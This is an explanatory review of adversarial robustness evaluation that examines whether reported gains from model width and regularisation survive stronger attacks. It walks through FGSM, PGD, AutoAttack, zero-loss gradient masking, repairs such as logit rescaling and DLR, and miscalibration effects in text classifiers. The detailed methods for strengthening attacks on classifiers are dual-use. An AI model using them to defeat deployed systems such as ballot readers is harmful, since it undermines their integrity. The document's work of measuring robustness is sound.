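# Do findings on model size and regularisation in adversarial robustness survive stronger attacks?

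## What adversarial accuracy measures, and the claims to be tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A change too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier switch from the correct class to a wrong one with high confidence. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep classifying inputs correctly whatever an attacker does within an agreed limit.

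Papers on adversarial robustness repeatedly report that larger networks are more robust than smaller ones, and that a particular regulariser (a term or constraint in training that limits the weights, the gradients or the changes in output) makes a network more robust. Nearly all the evidence comes from attacks, which are programs that search for adversarial examples and count how often they succeed. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so whether size and regularisation really help depends on how often attacks miss them, and on which networks.

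### Budgets and attacks

An attacker with no limit on changes could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, which would prove nothing about the classifier. Evaluations therefore fix a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm for measuring it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust networks by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for small colour photographs, on the view that no change of that size alters what a picture shows.

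The standard attacks follow gradients. A loss measures how wrong the network is on an image; the usual one, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size in that direction:

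x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct class, θ the weights of the network and L the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can restart it any number of times. For L2 budgets, both attacks divide the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking its sign (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020, *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*).

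Either way, the attack uses only the gradient's direction. If the loss is so close to zero that rounding errors distort that direction, or if something else in the network obscures it, the attack moves the wrong way even though adversarial examples still exist.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a stronger standard test, AutoAttack, from four attacks. The first is a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size. The second is the same algorithm with a different loss, a ratio of differences between class scores, and it pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help,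 based only on the network's outputs. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute it for a network of realistic size, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Papers instead report adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack.

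Adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. If a correctly classified test image has no adversarial example within the budget, every attack fails and the image is rightly counted as robust. If it has one but the attack misses it, the image is still counted as robust, which inflates the score. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, since anyone can check that the altered image is within the budget and misclassified, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there is none.

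The bound can be loose. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for the same network under several attacks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The network's accuracy was 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on that paper's MNIST network and measured 88.50%, compared with a reported 89.62%. The choice of attack made a much larger difference on another network in their comparison, where the cross-entropy attack left an accuracy of 89.48% and the attack with the alternative loss left 0%. Across 49 networks from published defences, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported for all but one, and for 13 of them it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

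Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, treat the problem as one of statistical bias. Ordinary test accuracy is an unbiased estimate whose random error shrinks with more test images, but an attack score is biased in the network's favour, and more test images don't remove the bias. They define a network's "obscurity" to an attack as its true adversarial risk minus its measured adversarial risk, where risk is the average loss. If the loss simply counts mistakes, risk is one minus accuracy, and obscurity is the amount by which adversarial accuracy overestimates true robust accuracy.

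In their measurements, the effect of stronger attacks also varied widely between defences. One defence, which had won a competition, used a second network to clean images before classifying them. It scored 75% in their replication of the original test and 0% when they attacked the whole system. For a network with PGD-based adversarial training, only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not an attack that estimates directions from the network's outputs instead of its gradients.

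### When the error cancels

Write A for adversarial accuracy, R for true robust accuracy and O for overestimation. For any network and any attack,

A = R + O, with O ≥ 0

and for a comparison of two networks under the same attack,

A₁ − A₂ = (R₁ − R₂) + (O₁ − O₂)

The measured difference is the true difference plus the difference in overestimation. If the attack misses equally many images on both networks, the last bracket is zero and the comparison is sound, even though both scores are too high. The comparison is biased when the error depends on the property that differs between the networks. For example, if wider networks, or networks with a certain regulariser, are harder to attack for numerical reasons, O is larger for those networks, and the measured benefit of width or the regulariser includes that increase.

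Two attack scores alone only loosely bound the true difference in robustness, R₁ − R₂. R₁ can lie anywhere between 0 and A₁, and R₂ anywhere between 0 and A₂, so the difference can lie anywhere between −A₂ and A₁. Narrowing this range requires either a stronger attack, which lowers the upper bounds, or a certificate, a mathematical proof of robustness for particular inputs, which supplies a lower bound. However, if an attack reduces a network's accuracy to 0%, then R and O are both zero for that network, and no later attack can change the figure.

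Lee and Chandrakasan report a case where the last bracket is large enough to reverse a ranking. They trained a small network with and without batch normalisation (extra layers that rescale the signals inside it) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under standard PGD, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the plain network kept 2.55% accuracy and the normalised one 6.26%. They then repaired two numerical failures in the attack, and allowed the unrepaired version as many tries as the repaired one. Under the repaired attack, the plain network fell to 1.67% and the normalised one to 0.07%. The normalised network went from 3.71 points ahead to 1.60 behind because the standard attack had missed successful perturbations for at least 6.19% of images on that network, compared with at least 0.88% on the plain one. Neither network is robust in any useful sense, and a difference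 of a point or two is no reason to choose between them. But the standard attack missed these images on conventional networks, which no one had designed to frustrate an attack.

### Capacity and adversarial training

Capacity is the size of a network, measured by its width (the number of filters or units in each layer), its depth (the number of layers) or its total number of parameters. These measures can differ, since a deep, narrow network may have as many parameters as a shallow, wide one. The most common regulariser, weight decay, penalises large weights. Others penalise steep gradients or outputs that change when the input does.

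Both choices arise under two regimes. In ordinary training the network sees clean images and learns to lower its average loss on them. In adversarial training an attack perturbs each image first, and the network learns from the perturbed version. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations δ that the budget allows, and E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training approximates it with FGSM or PGD. The quality of the attack matters in both training and testing.

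The same formulation gives a reason to expect larger networks to be more robust. A classifier for clean images only has to separate points, but a robust classifier has to separate boxes, each containing all the altered versions of an image within the budget. A boundary that separates the points may cut through the boxes. One that avoids them can be much more complicated, and a small network may be unable to represent it. However, this gives no reason to expect a large network to find that boundary with ordinary training, which does not reward it for doing so.

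### The capacity experiments of 2017

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started from a tiny convolutional network, with 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and a fully connected layer behind them, and doubled it four times, up to sixteen times the original scale. For CIFAR-10 they compared a residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider. They trained every size in three ways, on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples, and tested each network on clean images, against FGSM and against PGD. The final version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses L-infinity budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10. It gives the MNIST accuracies only as curves. For CIFAR-10 it gives numbers, in per cent:

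| Training | Test | Narrow | Ten times wider | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Clean | 92.7 | 95.2 | +2.5 |
| Clean images | FGSM | 27.5 | 32.7 | +5.2 |
| Clean images | PGD | 0.8 | 3.5 | +2.7 |
| FGSM examples | Clean | 87.4 | 90.3 | +2.9 |
| FGSM examples | FGSM | 90.9 | 95.1 | +4.2 |
| FGSM examples | PGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD examples | Clean | 79.4 | 87.3 | +7.9 |
| PGD examples | FGSM | 51.7 | 56.1 | +4.4 |
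| PGD examples | PGD | 43.7 | 45.8 | +2.1 |

Mądry and colleagues headed their results for clean training "Capacity alone helps", and that phrase was widely repeated. Under the heading, they claim only that more capacity raises robustness against one-step perturbations, especially when the perturbation budget is small. In an earlier revision, they wrote that it did so "significantly", and that training for much longer than clean accuracy requires also improves results on adversarial inputs. They removed both the word and the claim about longer training in the later revision. One would expect longer training to improve these results if it drove the loss towards zero and degraded the gradients used by the attack.

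The PGD scores in the table limit how much of the one-step gain can be real, because true robust accuracy cannot exceed the lowest score under any attack. It is therefore at most 0.8% for the narrow network and 3.5% for the wide one. This means FGSM overestimated the narrow network by 26.7 to 27.5 points and the wide one by 29.2 to 32.7. At least 1.7 of the wide network's 5.2-point advantage under FGSM came from this larger overestimate. The true difference is between −0.8 and +3.5 points, so for this pair of networks, capacity alone helps by a few points at most and may not help at all.

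After FGSM training, both networks were more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images. FGSM produces such a restricted set of perturbations that a network can learn to recognise them, an effect known as label leaking. PGD reduced both networks' accuracy to 0.0%, which a stronger attack cannot lower. Extra width added 4.2 points of accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training, but did not improve robustness here.

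The case for capacity is strongest for PGD training. On MNIST, the smallest networks failed to learn from PGD examples and gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images. No attack is needed to establish this finding, since a network that always gives the same answer is useless however robust it is. On CIFAR-10, the wide network fitted its perturbed training examples far more closely, with a training loss of 0.0218 against the narrow network's 1.11. On test images, its advantage was only 2.1 points under PGD, compared with 7.9 points on clean images. The wide network's advantage under attack came from its higher clean accuracy. Of the images each network classified correctly when clean, the narrow network still classified about 55% correctly under PGD, and the wide one about 52%.

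Errors in the attack could account for the 2.1-point gap. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network by the same group, apparently the wide one given its clean accuracy of 87.14%, and AutoAttack lowered its reported robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04%. This 3-point correction is larger than the gap, and their list has no narrow counterpart. Across five CIFAR-10 networks that rely on adversarial training, the difference between the cross-entropy attack alone and the full AutoAttack ranged from 0.71 points, for this network, to 3.58. Errors of that size would mostly cancel between two similar networks, but they vary by more than 2.1 points. A gain from width under PGD training is plausible, but this one pair of networks is too little evidence to establish it.

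Mądry and colleagues also used other attacks, including PGD on a loss that compares class scores directly, but they published CIFAR-10 results for these only on the wide network. They also reported that PGD, their main attack, failed on their MNIST network when given an L2 budget. It found no adversarial examples even at budgets large enough to change the digit itself, while an attack that used no gradients showed that the network was much less robust. They suspected that the first layer had learned to threshold pixel values and that this masked the gradient.

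### How the claim spread

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already reported that the effect of model size on robustness depended on the training method. It compared networks from half to twice a standard size. With adversarial training, larger networks were more robust, with some exceptions when the attack took several steps. With ordinary training, networks of an intermediate size were the most robust.

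*Security Matters* (2018), a survey of the field, repeats the simpler claim that capacity alone improves robustness, even with training on natural data only. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) points out that if small networks are the most vulnerable, the light models that run on embedded devices are a safety problem. In that paper's comparison, however, networks of 1.5 and 30.1 megabytes were about as vulnerable as one of 512.6 megabytes, though they also differed in architecture. Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), observes that several publications had suggested a link between capacity and robustness but none had tested it in isolated experiments.

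A year later, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) challenged this directly. It reports tests of networks with progressively wider layers against gradient attacks and the Carlini-Wagner attack, a slower, optimisation-based method. Wider networks held up better against the gradient attacks but were more vulnerable to Carlini-Wagner, and the paper concludes that capacity brings no real robustness. Its explanation is that larger networks have smaller gradients, which would make the gain a result of the attack used.

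## How a gradient attack misses adversarial examples that exist

Since FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's direction, small gradients alone should not stop them. They should fail only if the direction is wrong or the attack stops too soon. Lee and Chandrakasan found three causes of such failures on ordinarily trained networks. The loss may be so close to zero that rounding errors corrupt its gradient, the network's function may have kinks that make the gradient misleading after a large step, or the attack may take too few steps. They propose a fix for each, and all three can affect some networks more than others.

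### Zero loss

Before it outputs probabilities, a classifier computes a score zᵢ for each class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is −log p_y, which equals −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its derivative with respect to a logit is the softmax probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. That gives p_y − 1 for the correct class and pᵢ for each wrong one. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

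∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y)

The last form follows because the wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 − p_y. Each wrong class contributes the direction in which its score increases relative to the correct class's, weighted by its probability. If the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, all these weights are close to zero.

The loss on a correctly classified image approaches zero as the logit margin, the gap between the largest and second-largest logits, grows. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a small network (four convolutional and two fully connected layers) on CIFAR-10 without a regulariser and attacked it with FGSM at 8/255. The mean margin was 7.20 for images on which the attack succeeded and 18.73 for images on which it failed. With only two classes, a margin m gives a loss of log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the wrong class has probability 1/(1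 + eᵐ). At a margin of 7.20, both are about 0.00075. At 18.73, both are about 0.000000007, roughly 100,000 times smaller.

In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 0.000000007 equals 1. The next number the format can hold after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so 1 + e⁻ᵐ rounds to exactly 1 once e⁻ᵐ drops below 2⁻²⁴, which happens when the margin m exceeds 24 × ln 2, or about 16.6. The computed loss is then log 1 = 0.

At that point the gradient becomes wrong, though it may not vanish. The correct class's probability, p_y, rounds to 1, so p_y − 1 becomes 0, but 32-bit floating point can still represent the wrong class's tiny probability. The computed gradient therefore keeps the term that raises the wrong class's score and loses the equally weighted term that lowers the correct class's score. FGSM takes the sign of what remains and makes a full-sized step, which may raise the correct class's score faster than the wrong one's.

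At much larger margins the gradient becomes zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. For one image the two logits were 49.218 and −48.582, a gap of 97.8. The wrong class's probability should have been about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, below the smallest number that the 32-bit format holds at full precision (about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸), and the calculation returned zero. A similar-looking image with a gap of 36.6 still gave a non-zero gradient, although its loss, by the formula above, would also round to zero.

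Backpropagation computes gradients by working backwards from the output and multiplying at each step, so a zero gradient at the output makes every earlier gradient zero. FGSM then returns the image unchanged. A random start helps only if the gradient at the new point is not zero. On one of the ballot networks, a 20-layer residual network, the gradient at the first PGD step was zero for all 1,000 bubble images in the test. A linear classifier trained on the same data had no zero gradients on these images. Mahmood and colleagues add that common graphics hardware makes the problem worse because, by default, it runs convolutions in a faster format that stores a number's digits in 10 bits instead of 23.

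The resulting scores can rise with the perturbation budget, although true robust accuracy cannot, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Under a cross-entropy attack, the same architecture trained on a harder set of ballot images kept 16.8% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. With a loss that compares the logits directly, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% at both budgets. Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to observe zero gradients in undefended classifiers, but Lee and Chandrakasan had described the same problem in ordinary networks five years earlier.

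### Evidence that the attack is at fault

A large margin can also mean that an image is hard to push across the decision boundary, so the difference between 7.20 and 18.73 does not by itself show that the attack failed. Lee and Chandrakasan have two better pieces of evidence. First, they trained a second network of the same design with weight decay, computed FGSM perturbations on it, and applied them to the first network. This left an accuracy of 13.22%, while FGSM on the first network's own gradients, which should be the stronger attack, left 14.04%. Second, and more directly, repairing the loss lowered accuracy from 14.04% to 3.08% at the same budget, so the original attack had missed adversarial examples for at least 10.96% of the images.

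Margins can also grow without any change in robustness. Multiplying the final layer's weights and offsets by a constant c > 1 multiplies every logit, and so every margin, by c. The largest logit stays the largest for every input, so true robust accuracy doesn't change. Training on cross-entropy favours this inflation because larger margins lower the loss on images already classified correctly, and only a penalty on the weights counteracts it. In the small CIFAR-10 network without a regulariser, the repair lowered accuracy at 4/255 by 8.71 points under FGSM and 0.87 under PGD. With weight decay, it lowered accuracy by 4.48 and 0.19 points. Weight decay reduces the overestimation, while greater width increases it.

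Croce and Hein divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defence by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on each version. With the original logits, the computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the attack work, although all four versions classify every image identically.

### Repairs for zero loss

The simplest repair, which follows from that test, is to divide the logits by a constant T before computing the loss. With T = 10, a margin of 18.73 becomes 1.873, and the two-class loss rises from zero to about 0.14. The attacker uses the rescaled logits only to find a perturbation, then checks it on the original network.

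Another repair is to lower the loss for a wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. This is how a targeted attack works, except that any misclassification still counts as a success. With two classes, the loss for the wrong class is log(1 + eᵐ), or about 18.73 in the example, and the weight on its gradient is close to 1 instead of 0.000000007.

Lee and Chandrakasan compared these repairs on the small network without a regulariser. The figures are accuracies in per cent, so lower means a stronger attack:

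| Repair | FGSM, L-infinity 8/255 | PGD, L-infinity 4/255 | PGD, L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.04 | 2.55 | 3.82 |
| Logits divided by 10 | 3.51 | 2.06 | 0.11 |
| Logits divided by 100 | 4.51 | 2.26 | 0.28 |
| Random class as target | 4.20 | 2.03 | 0.25 |
| Least likely class as target | 6.52 | 2.67 | 1.39 |
| Second most likely class as target | 3.08 | 1.68 | 0.03 |

Aiming for the second most likely class worked best in every column. It is usually the easiest class to reach. The least likely class is so hard to reach that aiming for it was worse than no repair in one of the three tests. Dividing by 100 was weaker than dividing by 10. A very large divisor makes all the probabilities nearly equal, so the gradient averages over all nine wrong classes, including those the attack has little chance of reaching.

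The exponentials cause the trouble, and a loss can do without them. The Carlini-Wagner margin loss is the best wrong logit minus the correct one:

CW(x, y) = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y

It is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. Until then, its gradient is the direction in which the second most likely class gains on the correct one, which is nearly what the second-class target gives for a confident network. As Croce and Hein point out, however, this loss still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle mask its gradient too. They designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) to remove that dependence:

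DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

Here π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the ratio unchanged. Logits of 20, 1.27 and 0, with the first class correct, give −0.94, and so do logits of 2,000, 127 and 0. For a correctly classified image, the value lies between −1 and 0. The denominator favours the perturbations most likely to change the decision, which bring the runner-up close to the top class while the third class stays behind.

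The DLR formula needs at least three classes. AutoAttack's targeted version, which tries to produce a specific wrong class, needs four because it also uses the fourth-largest logit. For their two-class ballot networks, Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator, which turns DLR back into the margin loss, and the attack still worked.

Croce and Hein used all three losses to attack 43 networks from published defences, with L-infinity budgets. Under their version of PGD, average accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. For L2 budgets, the choice of loss made little difference.

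### Floating-point error and the choice of scale

A fixed divisor cannot suit every image, since margins vary from image to image and change during the attack. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, attribute overestimated robustness to the relative error of computed gradients. Above a certain margin, the computed gradient is zero, a relative error of 100%. They also note that many images have smaller margins, so underflow (numbers too small for the format to hold) cannot explain every failure. Their loss, MIFPE, divides an image's logits by its current margin, which gives every image a margin of 1, and then applies cross-entropy. The attack recomputes the divisor at each step and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient.

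Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out which rescaled margin is best. Suppose the original margin is Δ and the attacker rescales it to t. The part of the gradient that moves the runner-up against the top class then has the coefficient

(t / Δ) × (1 − p_top)

where p_top is the top class's probability after rescaling. If t is large, 1 − p_top is tiny, and if t is small, t/Δ is tiny. They assume a rounding error with a fixed maximum size (2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers), so the relative error is smallest where the coefficient is largest.

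In the two-class case this means maximising t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28 with a value of 0.278. At t = 1 the value is 0.269, so the earlier choice of 1 was already close to optimal. With more classes the best t depends on all the logits, and the improved loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes it before every step. The two losses performed almost identically, as the two-class calculation would suggest, and never differed by more than 0.2 points on any network in the comparison.

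MIFPE's improvement over plain cross-entropy is larger. Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on 15 CIFAR-10 networks from published defences, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. For 14 of them, accuracy was between 0.45 and 3.18 percentage points lower under MIFPE than under cross-entropy. The other network, a defence named neural level sets, had an accuracy of 79.12% under cross-entropy and 40.15% under MIFPE, close to the 39.77% under AutoAttack. The margin and DLR losses also reduced that network's accuracy far more than cross-entropy did, to 40.07% and 45.10%. But both were weaker than cross-entropy on three of the 15 networks, possibly because they use only two or three of the ten logits.

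Rounding may not account for all of this improvement. A fixed absolute error is a good model of the subtraction p_y − 1, but in most floating-point operations the error is proportional to the result, and rescaling does not reduce it. Rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class receives, even in exact arithmetic, so it can strengthen an attack on a network that has no rounding problem. Running the unscaled attack in 64-bit arithmetic would separate the two effects. Rescaling does not fix every failure, since a network trained with MMA kept 47.05% accuracy under T-MIFPE but 39.76% under AutoAttack.

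### Kinks

Most image classifiers contain functions with kinks, points where the slope changes abruptly. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so backpropagation passes no gradient through a unit whose input is negative. Max pooling outputs the largest value in a small window of the image, and backpropagation passes no gradient to the other values.

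The gradient at the original image thus depends only on the units that are active there. A perturbation can turn other units on, turn active ones off, or change which value in a max-pooling window is largest, so the perturbed image has a different set of active units. In Lee and Chandrakasan's small CIFAR-10 network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units, and larger steps switched more.

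Their repair adapts a method Athalye and colleagues (2018) designed to break defences with non-differentiable parts. The forward pass, which computes the classification, uses the real network, while the backward pass, which computes the gradient, uses smooth functions in place of those with kinks. Softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), replaces ReLU. A unit with input −0.1 passes back none of the gradient through ReLU but about 0.48 of it through softplus, so units that are close to switching on contribute to the attack's direction. A p-norm, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers, replaces max pooling, usually with p = 5. In a window with the values 1.0 and 0.9, max pooling sends the whole gradient to the first, while the 5-norm gives them weights of about 0.69 and 0.45.

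The effect is usually small, about one percentage point for PGD and for FGSM with a random start. It was much larger for plain FGSM on a 28-layer wide residual network trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where accuracy fell from 49.74% to 39.69%. Under PGD, the same repair lowered that network's accuracy only from 4.06% to 3.79%. Plain FGSM is more affected because it covers the whole distance in one step using a single gradient, so kinks are mainly a reason to distrust comparisons that use FGSM.

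No smooth substitute was best everywhere. ELU and CELU often beat softplus when Lee and Chandrakasan repaired only the kinks, but softplus was generally best when they also repaired the zero loss. In a few cases, the smooth substitutes did worse than another random start. A network trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, kept 7.94% accuracy under PGD with restarts alone and 7.98% with the smooth substitutes.

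### Too few steps

Even when its gradient is accurate at every step, PGD can miss adversarial examples because it takes too few steps. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with excessive weight decay, a penalty that they strengthened as training progressed. They compared it with the same network trained without a regulariser, using PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 and the repairs for zero loss and kinks already in place. After 5 steps, the network with excessive weight decay kept 7.11% accuracy and the other kept 0.12%. After 100 steps, both were below 0.1%. A researcher who ran only five steps would have wrongly concluded that weight decay raised accuracy under attack by seven points.

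One remedy is to take more steps, but each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, which takes a lot of compute for large models and large test sets. Lee and Chandrakasan instead looked for a better starting point. They noticed that when PGD succeeded from a random start, both the loss and the gradient had grown quickly at each step. This suggested starting where the loss has high curvature, meaning that its gradient changes quickly.

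The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. The gradient changes fastest along its principal eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, H has 3,072 rows and columns, and computing it in full is too expensive. The product of H with a single vector is cheap to approximate, however. The attacker draws a random unit vector d, computes the gradient at the image x and at a nearby point x + δd, and takes the difference:

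H·d ≈ ( ∇ₓL(x + δd) − ∇ₓL(x) ) / δ

Multiplying a vector by H stretches it most along the principal eigenvector, so the result points more in that direction than d did. Repeating the multiplication would bring it closer, but Lee and Chandrakasan do it only once. They scale the result to unit length, multiply it by the perturbation budget and use it as PGD's first displacement from the image. This takes two gradient computations. A variant, based on the BFGS method from numerical optimisation, uses the same kind of gradient difference to estimate the inverse of H. It needs much more memory because it stores a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix for each image.

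With five gradient computations, the network with excessive weight decay kept 7.11% accuracy against five plain steps, 4.82% against the eigenvector start and 3.60% against the BFGS start. Both starts used two of the computations, leaving three for steps. They make a five-gradient attack stronger, but most of the overestimate in accuracy remains, since accuracy after 100 steps was below 0.1%. Taking more steps is safer when the computing budget allows it.

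The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength if the step size is wrong. Croce and Hein observed that the loss under PGD with a fixed step size levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and small steps gave no better final results. Their adaptive version starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget. At intervals, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss found has stopped improving. With cross-entropy loss, average accuracy across the 43 defences was 54.84% under the most successful fixed setting and 54.00% under the adaptive version, a smaller difference than changing the loss made.

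### The compensated attack

More attempts make any attack stronger, so a repaired attack has to win at equal cost before anyone can credit the repairs. Lee and Chandrakasan arrange theirs as a cascade, in which each stage attacks only the images that survived every earlier stage. For PGD the stages are:

1. plain PGD
2. PGD from the eigenvector start
3. PGD with the second most likely class as target
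4. the eigenvector start and the changed target together
5. both of these with smooth substitutes for ReLU and max pooling

Each stage uses nine gradient computations, either all for attack steps or two for the starting point and seven for steps. An image counts as correctly classified only if all five stages fail. The baseline is plain PGD with five random starts of nine steps each, so both attacks use at most 45 gradient computations per image. If a repair does not suit a network, the baseline can be stronger, because the computation would have been better used on another random start.

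Single-step attacks are tested in four stages: no repair, the repair for zero loss, the repair for kinks, and both repairs. In the baseline, FGSM with a random start is run from four starts. Plain FGSM has no random element, so repeating it gives the same perturbation. Its baseline therefore has only one distinct attempt, while the compensated attack has four, and part of the drop in the FGSM results comes from the extra attempts.

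The PGD results are the fairer measure. Across eight combinations of dataset and architecture, all trained without a regulariser, the repairs for zero loss and kinks lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 6.19 points under PGD and by 1.10 to 21.77 points under plain FGSM.

The compensated attack also needs far less computation than AutoAttack. It uses 45 gradient computations per image, while AutoAttack uses at least 4,900 steps by the count of Yu and colleagues.

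### Overestimation from miscalibration alone

The earliest well-known case of zero loss was defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016. It trains a network with a softmax whose logits are divided by a temperature T. To reach the usual confidence, the network has to produce logits T times as large, and these remain large when the division stops after training. With a temperature of 20, a margin that would have been 3 becomes 60. Lee and Chandrakasan recount that the defence withstood attacks that used the network's own gradients, but that Papernot and colleagues found in 2017 that perturbations not computed from those gradients could break it, and named this gradient masking. In the same year, Carlini and Wagner traced the gradient attacks' failure to large margins and a loss of zero.

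A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on 80% of the inputs to which it assigns 80% confidence. Dividing a trained network's logits by a positive constant, called the temperature, changes its confidence but not its decisions, so any resulting change in adversarial accuracy must come from the attack.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, ran this experiment on text classifiers. Their main example is DeBERTa, a language model they trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. They made one version extremely overconfident with a very low temperature, and another extremely underconfident with a very high one. Four standard attacks then altered the reviews. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, and DeepWordBug misspells them.

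They also tested two corrections that an attacker can make. In the first, recalibration, the attacker finds the temperature that gives the correct labels of a validation set the highest likelihood. In the second, a direct search, the attacker runs DeepWordBug on a validation set at different temperatures and keeps the one that leaves the lowest accuracy. In both cases the attacker uses the rescaled network to find the altered texts and then tries them on the original. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

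| Network and correction | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.96 | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| Overconfident | 88.96 | 37.71 | 54.35 | 59.29 | 65.60 |
| Overconfident, recalibrated | 88.96 | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.45 | 21.64 |
| Underconfident | 88.96 | 31.21 | 20.98 | 25.17 | 32.18 |
| Underconfident, recalibrated | 88.96 | 31.52 | 21.89 | 27.58 | 31.52 |
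| Underconfident, direct search | 88.96 | 31.44 | 17.82 | 20.86 | 21.98 |

Overconfidence tripled accuracy under TextFooler and DeepWordBug without making any decision more robust, and recalibration removed nearly all of the increase. Overconfidence also weakened BAE, which uses no gradients. This kind of attack tests changes by measuring how much each one shifts the predicted probability. If the probability stays close to 1 whatever the change, the attack has little information to guide its search. An attack that relies on predicted probabilities can therefore fail in this way even if it doesn't use gradients.

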